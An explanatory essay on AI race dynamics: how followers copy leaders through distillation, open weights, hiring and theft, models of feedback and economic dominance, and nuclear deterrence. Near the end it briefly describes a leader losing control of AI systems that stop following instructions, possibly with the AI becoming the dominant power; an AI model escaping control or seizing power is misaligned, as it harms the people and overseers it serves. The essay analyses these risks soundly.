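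The leader's own AI can also help its rivals. Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. If a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, it would take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. OpenAI might forbid competitors to do this, but Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown how it could enforce the ban, legally or technically. The follower would still need enough chips for the training run, and using GPT-8 would not necessarily reveal how OpenAI made it. Even so, Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research, and gives this as one of the reasons they have stayed close.

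A leader can keep its best model for internal use, which avoids helping its rivals and hides part of its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competition in which rivals can observe a company's new abilities only after a delay, and a longer delay lets the company build a larger lead before they respond. If capability grows 10-fold a year, a three-month delay hides a 1.8-fold improvement. At 100-fold a year, it hides a 3.2-fold improvement. Comparisons of public models could therefore understate the leader's advantage most when progress is fastest. But an unreleased model earns no money from customers, which makes it harder to pay for the next one.

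### Whether the gap or the time matters more

After Kokotajlo published his correction, a commenter asked whether the ability to dominate others would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied in the discussion below his review that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". If the commenter is right, the correction weakens the original argument less than Kokotajlo thought. With a private share of 10%, the time lead in the table falls from six months to five weeks, but the capability gap nearly doubles.

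Whether the leader's gap in capability matters more than its lead in time probably depends on what the leader wants to do. In cyberspace, a leader whose AI finds weaknesses that the follower's AI can neither find nor repair could exploit them immediately, so the capability gap would matter more than the number of weeks. But Chan and colleagues point out that defences in such digital fields could also improve at the speed of AI. A follower might then protect itself with a somewhat weaker system, and the leader would need a large capability gap to get past it.

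Physical projects take more time. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI may have to wait for experiments and new supply chains, and that people still have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. A leader that designed a much better weapon or factory would have to build it before the follower had an equally good design. Five weeks would seldom be enough, however large the initial capability gap.

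Leaders might also gain if leaks and spying speed up less than the technology does, as Kokotajlo originally argued. After his correction, he still thought this would help a leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of time leads. He was comfortable predicting only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely in an AI take-off than in past periods of rapid change.

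## How followers catch up

The arithmetic of leads does not show whether copying speeds up when research does. A follower can copy in six main ways. It can read published research, hire people who did the work, train on the leader's outputs, build on open-weight models, pay to use the leader's model, or steal that model. These methods give the follower anything from a bare idea to a finished system, and the leader can block some of them more easily than others.

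### Published research and staff moves

A published result reveals an idea but seldom all the details. Working from limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has shown that something can be done, others know it is worth the effort.

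The follower still has to find out which version of the idea works, and then train a model for perhaps three months while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. Ideas also reach the leaders, because the big American companies read the academic literature and can study open models like anyone else. Publication therefore speeds up both sides and does little to make up for a follower's shortage of chips.

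Followers can also learn by hiring, because staff know things that may never be published, such as which experiments failed. Meta is a recent test of how much this helps. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick scored almost 11 points below OpenAI's o3, released the same month, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Meta then hired heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored less than 3 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch AI's later data, which is within the margin of error. But Meta also had computing power equivalent to around a million H100s, so hiring can't be the only reason the gap narrowed. Chinese developers have more trouble hiring this way, because the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

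### Distillation and open weights

Epoch AI describes the results of training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so a very small model can't gain all of a larger model's ability this way.

Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the R1 figure. Google has made a similar complaint. One actor allegedly prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East.

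Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation lets a developer reach a broad set of abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use. To reason well in many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error at large scale, and the follower still needs the compute for that training.

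A follower can use an open-weight model without doing its own training run. The release of DeepSeek's R1 prompted several other Chinese companies to release their weights, including Baidu, which had previously favoured closed models. But such a release raises other developers only to the level of the best open model, which is behind the leader's. It helps universities and small companies much more than it helps DeepSeek or Moonshot catch up with OpenAI.

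The supply of open models also depends on whether their owners release the weights. Meta's Llama models were the best-known open ones before R1, but its Muse Spark is closed. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights has grown. Meta released Llama 2 on the day it announced it, waited 96 days to release Llama 3.1, and never released the weights of Behemoth, a later model.

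Even a free model can be too big to use. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the files for Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that the set-up Mozilla describes for serving it has at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

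### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A follower that pays for access to the leader's model can use it as a researcher or programmer, as well as collect its answers. This is the basis of Whitfill's fast-follower argument, in which a rival uses GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Rivals would then benefit from the leader's self-improvement loop, while only the leader would bear its full cost.

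The argument is stronger about cost than about time. OpenAI would have GPT-8 before anyone could buy it, so it could start on GPT-9 first. A rival with the same chips and equally good ideas would start and finish later. To take the lead, the rival would need more compute, a better idea or a leader that slowed down. But it could stay close for much less money, which might still ruin a leader that had to recover the cost of every generation.

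A leader could respond by keeping its best model for internal use and losing revenue, or by selling only limited access, choosing its customers or capping how much they use. A cap could prevent a rival from renting anything like the leader's own AI workforce, but one tight enough to stop distillation would probably turn away large customers too. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected are only 1% of what OpenAI's compute could generate in a day, but they equal about 800 years of one researcher's work at Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per working day.

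Developers can also forbid customers to build competing models, but the ban is hard to enforce. It is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, so developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service, @IT reports. Governments have stronger tools. In late July 2026, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and suggested that it might impose sanctions or bar American companies from using Chinese models. Such penalties would come after the follower already had its new model.

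The leader's remaining option is to sell something that helps rivals less, such as a weaker general model, a strong but narrow one, or only the products that its AI designs. Companies already do a mild version of this. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. DeepSeek is struggling with these obstacles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

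None of these measures would prevent the theft of a model's weights. Stolen weights would give a follower the leader's best internal model at once, without having to train a model or imitate the leader's answers. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and the weights alone don't reveal the methods that produced them. There is much less public evidence about theft than about distillation. *AI 2027* makes such a theft central to its story, but it is fiction. The risk matters more if leaders keep their best models to themselves, because each theft would then be worth more.

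### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. It said it limited access because the model was far better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses in software and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Epoch AI checked the public evidence by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. This independently supports at least the claim about exploits.

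Whatever the motive, the restriction also kept the model from most competitors. That changed in June, when Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just over five weeks later, on 16 July. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judges that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's success, and that most of the distillation was probably from Fable. He also thinks distillation was far from the whole explanation, since K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model yet. If he is right about Fable, a follower benefited from the leader's new model within weeks of being able to buy it.

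A leader that holds back a model for security reasons may also lose some customers to followers. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the American government's unpredictable approach to granting access to Fable and OpenAI's Sol was pushing users towards Chinese open-weight models.

### When weak loops reinforce each other

Copying may also speed up the whole field. Burtsev's reproduction number, which measures whether gains grow or fade from one cycle to the next, can apply to a network of developers as well as to a single developer. So developers too weak to sustain the self-improvement loop alone may be able to sustain it together.

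Suppose each of three developers has a reproduction number of 0.6. A gain at one of them leads to a gain 60% as large in the next cycle, then 36%, and soon fades away. Now suppose each developer also gains 0.25 times as much as either of the other two gained in the previous cycle. If all three make the same gain, each receives 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 times as much in the next cycle. After ten cycles the gain is 2.6 times its original size, although each developer's own reproduction number is still 0.6.

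Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix, K, where the entry in row i and column j is the benefit to developer i from a gain at developer j. The diagonal entries are each developer's own feedback. The largest eigenvalue of K is the network's reproduction number. It is 1.1 in the example, and small gains grow as they circulate whenever it is above 1.

He then compares three imaginary worlds. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader's own number is exactly 1. In the second, every developer's own number is below 1, but they share a great deal. In the third, blocs of countries compete hard and share unevenly, with a network number of about 1.15.

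| World | Research effort | Delay before a gain feeds back | Years to human level | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Open exchange gives the shortest take-off despite having the least research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories. All the parameters are illustrative, including the amount of exchange, so the table can't be used to estimate how long a real take-off would last. It does show that secrecy could hurt a leader. A leader whose own number is below 1 may end up with a bigger lead in a much slower field if it cuts itself off from the others, while one whose own number is well above 1 loses far less by working alone. Nobody has measured which case applies to any real company.

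### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have measured the lag of open-weight models more often than any other, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI looks for the date when closed models had the same score on its index as an open model. A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks instead measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open model doing so. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted a trend to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

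*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, as does the newest of its own studies that Epoch AI lists in *Open-weight models*. The most recent figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

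| Date | Source | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark study | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark study | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |
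| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The difference between public and private tests probably comes from training, since questions from a public test can slip into the training data and developers can train models on similar tasks. Private questions make this harder. But the lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower those models' scores. OpenAI also had access to one of the private tests, which may have helped closed models. The study suggests that the lag in real work is even longer than on private tests, but describes this as speculation.

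Followers may also lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. If the pattern holds for AI research, which also consists of long projects, short tests would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

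A lag in months doesn't measure how dangerous or useful the follower's model is. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was also months behind, yet for about $1,000 each it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

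The evidence conflicts on whether followers are getting closer. AISI's later figure is shorter than the lag of six to ten months it found for most of 2025. The 17-benchmark study found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. The time roughly halved with each era, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents.

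Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. In the 17-benchmark study, R1 passed several of o1's scores after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues find that R1 fell 12 points short of o1, so they date the catch-up to an improved version in May, which gives a lag of 8.5 months for the same developers and breakthrough. Their measure also doesn't account for what the leaders did next. New frontier models came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era, so the followers were about two releases behind in the reasoning era and nearly three in the agent era. Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. This was a smaller lag than before, but he added that more now happens in each month.

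As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, so it depends on the follower's future chips and access. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had improved their defences against distillation. Z.ai had allegedly already delayed releases for lack of chips.

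Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives the average lag since 2023. In November 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Two months earlier, the best open model had been only three points behind the leader. The gap widened partly because American companies had released much stronger models and partly because the index had added new tests.

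The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 was ahead at its most expensive setting, but that the leading models were all tied at 62 at the setting below that. Releases are so frequent that any lead may last only until the next one. So far, faster research has not let one company publicly pull away from its nearest rivals, and followers with far fewer chips have stayed within a year of the leaders.

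### Models kept inside companies

Public comparisons start when a model is released, but its developer can use it for research as soon as it works. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable. If an open model matched Fable four months after that release, it would arrive nearly eight months after Anthropic could first use a model of that class. Followers also test their models before release, so the true gap would be somewhat smaller.

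OpenAI has told outsiders something about what it holds back. In November 2026 Pachocki published its figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to the next internal model. Perplexity leaves out everything a model learns in later training, so the figures can't be converted into months of progress. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic, by contrast, had METR's most informative evidence redacted to avoid helping its rivals.

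If a leader stopped releasing its best models and stopped publishing how it made them, followers could no longer read about them, download them, distil them or pay to use them. The main ways left to learn from the leader would be hiring its staff and stealing its weights.

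## When a lead could become lasting dominance

A leader that blocked most copying could stay ahead for longer, but it would need more than better AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. Its models would have to speed up research enough to keep rivals behind. It would then have to turn its better AI into income or weapons that gave it a position nobody else could contest.

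The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for AI to change a state's power: through military force and deterrence, the resources a state can draw on, and how well it understands and adapts to events. Most arguments about dominance concern force or resources. Force could work faster than economic growth, but it has to overcome nuclear weapons. Growth needs no attack but gives rivals years to respond.

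### The argument that the first to automate research wins

METR's findings at Anthropic support the research step, though no company has yet publicly pulled away from its nearest rivals. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect this to change once AI can do all the research. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could then be the difference between roughly human-level and substantially superhuman AI. If chips or electricity ran short, the leader's AI could help design better chips and produce them faster.

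The leader would next use its AI to develop weapons. Amadori and colleagues' list includes cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge swarms of coordinated drones, new biological weapons and defences against nuclear missiles. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Finally, the leader would use threats or force to shut down all other AI programmes, which would make its position permanent.

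Because of this last step, a short lead might be enough for lasting dominance. The leader would only have to stay ahead until it could stop everyone else.

Some supporters hope to avoid an attack. Aschenbrenner suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Both proposals assume that the loser would have no better option than to accept.

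### RAND's model of economic dominance

A leader might also become dominant by growing richer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies, a leader and a follower. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. This depends on whether the gap is growing, not on its initial size.

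The model has three main gaps. T is the gap in technology, meaning how good each side's AI is. D is the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI. H is the gap in hardware. Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means that the two are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change like this:

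dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The letters λ and β have different meanings here from those in Jones's equation. φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which widens the gaps for between three months and two years and then fades. β is how much a developer learns from having its AI in wide use, and ρ is how much having better AI increases its use. τ limits deployment when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, and the leader learns only from the AI that runs. Y is the income gap, and μ is how much of a higher income goes into more hardware.

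The three λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. A negative value means the gap closes as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years. Sytsma always makes λ₂ and λ₃ negative, but lets λ₁ be positive or negative.

When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, income (Y) is given by Y = T + D. When investment responds slowly, Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D), where K is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, which takes years to adjust. The model also assumes that AI can do any job a person can.

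A positive λ₁ indicates an intelligence explosion, because a gap in technology then widens on its own. If λ₁ is 0.5 and the other terms are zero, T doubles every 1.4 years. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good as the follower's, it would be 4 times as good after 1.4 years, 16 times as good after 2.8 years and 256 times as good after 4.2 years.

The gaps can also grow when λ₁ is negative. Wider use improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. If hardware is plentiful, this "development flywheel" overcomes copying when

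βρ > λ₁λ₂

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, and T and D start out equal. If β and ρ are both 0.3, then βρ is 0.09, which is above the threshold of 0.04. Each gap loses 20% of its size a year to copying but gains 30% from the other, so both grow by about 10% a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, then βρ is 0.01, which is below the threshold, and both gaps shrink by about 10% a year.

Hardware shortages interrupt the flywheel but can start another feedback loop. A richer leader buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and becomes richer still. When investment is fast, this loop widens the gaps if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). A chip shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can better afford to buy more chips.

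### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, covering four lengths of head start and both fast and slow investment. In 20% to 24% of runs, the two economies moved back towards equality. In many of the others, the income gap reached 100-fold within 20 years, which would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

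| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The remaining runs diverged more slowly. After 20 years, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower, but Sytsma counts these runs as decisive advantages because the gap was still growing.

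Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an explosion term. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached the gap through investment in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage. Sytsma's summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took three years.

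Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One strategy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and its construction of new hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries.

| Follower's policy | 100-fold gap prevented, with an explosion | 100-fold gap prevented, without one |
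|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the outcome, it caused an average delay of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial worked against an explosion about 25% of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small.

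### What the assumptions settle in advance

The result depends heavily on how often the model includes an explosion. Sytsma draws λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of runs start with a positive value. Under the model's stability conditions, all of these runs eventually diverge, so the roughly 20% of runs that converge must come from the other three-eighths.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had the explosion term, and 1,942 of these, or about 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Only about 5% of the remaining 1,500 did. If the chance of a positive λ₁ were 10% instead, the same model would produce a 100-fold gap in about 13% of runs. With Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion, the figure would be between 27% and 49%. That range is probably too high, because a software explosion makes λ₁ positive only if the leader keeps enough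 of the gains from reaching the follower.

The upper limit of 0.50 also comes from Eth and Davidson's work. Sytsma assumes that automated research would quadruple the present growth rate of AI software, that half of the extra progress matters to the economy, and that a quarter of that half stays with the leader. Sytsma also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, which may be true for months but is hard to believe for 20 years, given how closely followers have kept up so far.

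The units are also inconsistent. The calculation gives a rise in T of about 0.5 in a year, but the equation multiplies λ₁ by the current T. The two agree only when T is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that, the equation makes the gap widen faster than the calculation supports, which makes extreme outcomes much easier to reach over 20 years.

Long head starts add to the effect. With average values and fast investment, a two-year head start would make the leader about seven times as rich as the follower even without feedback, compared with about 1.3 times for a three-month head start. However, Sytsma notes that if copying sped up as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though at a very large size.

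Denial also does poorly against an explosion partly because of how the experiment is set up. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, while λ₁ can be as high as 0.50, so denial removes the explosion term only when that term is already tiny. The experiment doesn't show that a policy aimed directly at the leader's AI research would fail.

Sytsma describes the results as showing how such an economy behaves under idealised conditions, not as forecasts. The model includes no alliances, wars or AI accidents, and no evidence exists for the values of β and ρ, which run from 0 to 1. The more reliable finding is that, in runs without an explosion, a lead can still grow without limit but seldom becomes enormous within 20 years, and a determined follower can usually prevent it.

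Sytsma also argues, without relying on the simulations, that DeepSeek nearly matched the ability of American models in January 2025 but did not close the gaps in hardware or in how widely each economy used AI. One country could therefore still pull ahead of another whose models were equally good.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. It describes how industrialising countries pulled away from the rest and presents American policy as a way to lead the next such change. The industrialising countries became much richer than the others, but no single country came to produce nearly everything.

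Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why AI might be different. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Suppose two closed economies start with 60% and 40% of world output and follow the same accelerating curve. By the time the larger economy's output approaches infinity, the smaller one's has only tripled.

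Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. A leader with a quarter of world output, about the American share today, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely with one another and had the same AI. It would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible, because a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

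No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Chips, for example, depend on machines and skills from many countries. But if losing trade cut every country's output to a third of its earlier level, the leader's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that later doubled every year would soon recover.

Forethought finds copying a more serious objection. Foreign companies could buy the leader's robots and take them apart. The leader's AI would also be most valuable where factories and workers already exist, and most of these are abroad. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks a group of allies might refuse to sell to authoritarian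 rivals, or a small group that had seized power might refuse to sell to everyone else, but it is unsure whether either would succeed.

An economic lead might also end by itself, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought argues that before then, the leader could claim resources nobody owns, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader could take most of the Sun's energy, a temporary lead would become permanent.

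A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation could outgrow all the others with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion, provided that nobody attacks it and no very strong blockade cuts it off. Those conditions would be hard for a small country to meet if others could see that it was about to overtake them. If software progress levelled off while industry still had years of growth ahead, other countries would also have time to obtain equally good AI and build factories of their own.

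### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two degrees of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for example by destroying their power grids and communications with a cyberweapon, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that threat.

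A leader could try to remove a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, disabling its command systems or building a near-perfect missile defence. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most or all cognitive tasks, will not end nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he expects rivals to find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

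A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how certain of success an attacker would have to be. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys all of the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. The attack is worth making only if the prize is worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when the chance of success is 50%, about 12 when it is 90%, and about 2 when it is 99%. If AI made a disarming strike much more likely to succeed but still unreliable, a cautious leader would not launch one.

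The same paper assumes that the winner of an AGI race dominates absolutely and need not fear retaliation, but that is the point in dispute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves the question open by treating the winner's advantage as a number between 0 (no advantage) and 1 (winner takes all).

A leader with better weapon designs would still have to build the weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which gives little reason to expect AI to produce military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength still depends on having large numbers of drones and other important weapons, and robotics may progress too slowly for the leader to build them before rivals respond.

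A leader could still ruin a rival without dominating the world. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. A state might take enormous risks to avoid this, even if its nuclear weapons protected it from invasion.

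Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if such a strike were impossible, because a state might be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis if it doubted they would survive. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might overestimate their strength. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extraordinarily risky. An obvious intelligence explosion could change that judgement.

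### Theft, sabotage and loss of control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single step in AI ability would bring dominance. They number the levels of ability and suggest that a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, dominance would require a very large lead, and rivals would have several ways to prevent such a lead.

One way for rivals to catch up is to steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop the most determined operations by well-resourced states. Better AI could strengthen security, but nobody knows whether it will help defenders more than attackers.

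Rivals might also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles. This could stop a project almost at once, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers. The threat is most believable when a rival expects to lose everything otherwise, but that is also when the leader has most reason to hide or protect its work.

A leader might also lose control of its AI. If the most powerful systems no longer follow instructions, no person or state holds a decisive advantage, though Rendall and colleagues point out that the AI itself might become the dominant power. An intelligence explosion could create the largest lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it also makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time to test each system before the next one arrives. This objection to lasting human dominance is much weaker if AI can help to solve the control problem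 as quickly as it improves, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt but can't rule out.

They use these objections to argue that states should not race to build AGI even if they care only about their own interests. Their argument uses a simple table of payoffs to one side. Where a cell has two numbers, the second allows for their objections:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
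| Race | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

With the original payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because of the danger of war, misuse and loss of control, and the payoff for racing alone because winning may not bring dominance. A side then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

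But in the revised table, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. They also say that only the order of the numbers matters, yet a reduction from 4 to 3.5 would leave the original dilemma in place. Their case therefore depends mainly on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. If racing made the rival certain to race, a state would get 1 by racing. Its expected payoff from holding back would be 3 times the probability that the rival also held back, which is more than 1 whenever that probability is above one-third. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

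### Companies and states

A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between two superpowers. An American company could take nearly the whole market from its American rivals without changing the balance between the United States and China.

States have armies, courts and the power to tax, and they control the land and electricity that data centres need, so a company that approached dominance would first have to overcome its own government. The danger inside a leading state may be that a small group uses obedient AI to take over the government. Amadori and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether a state that won the race would stay stable.

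Forethought finds it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating research before its rivals, then using its better models to attract money and buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, since AI alone can't make steel or robots.

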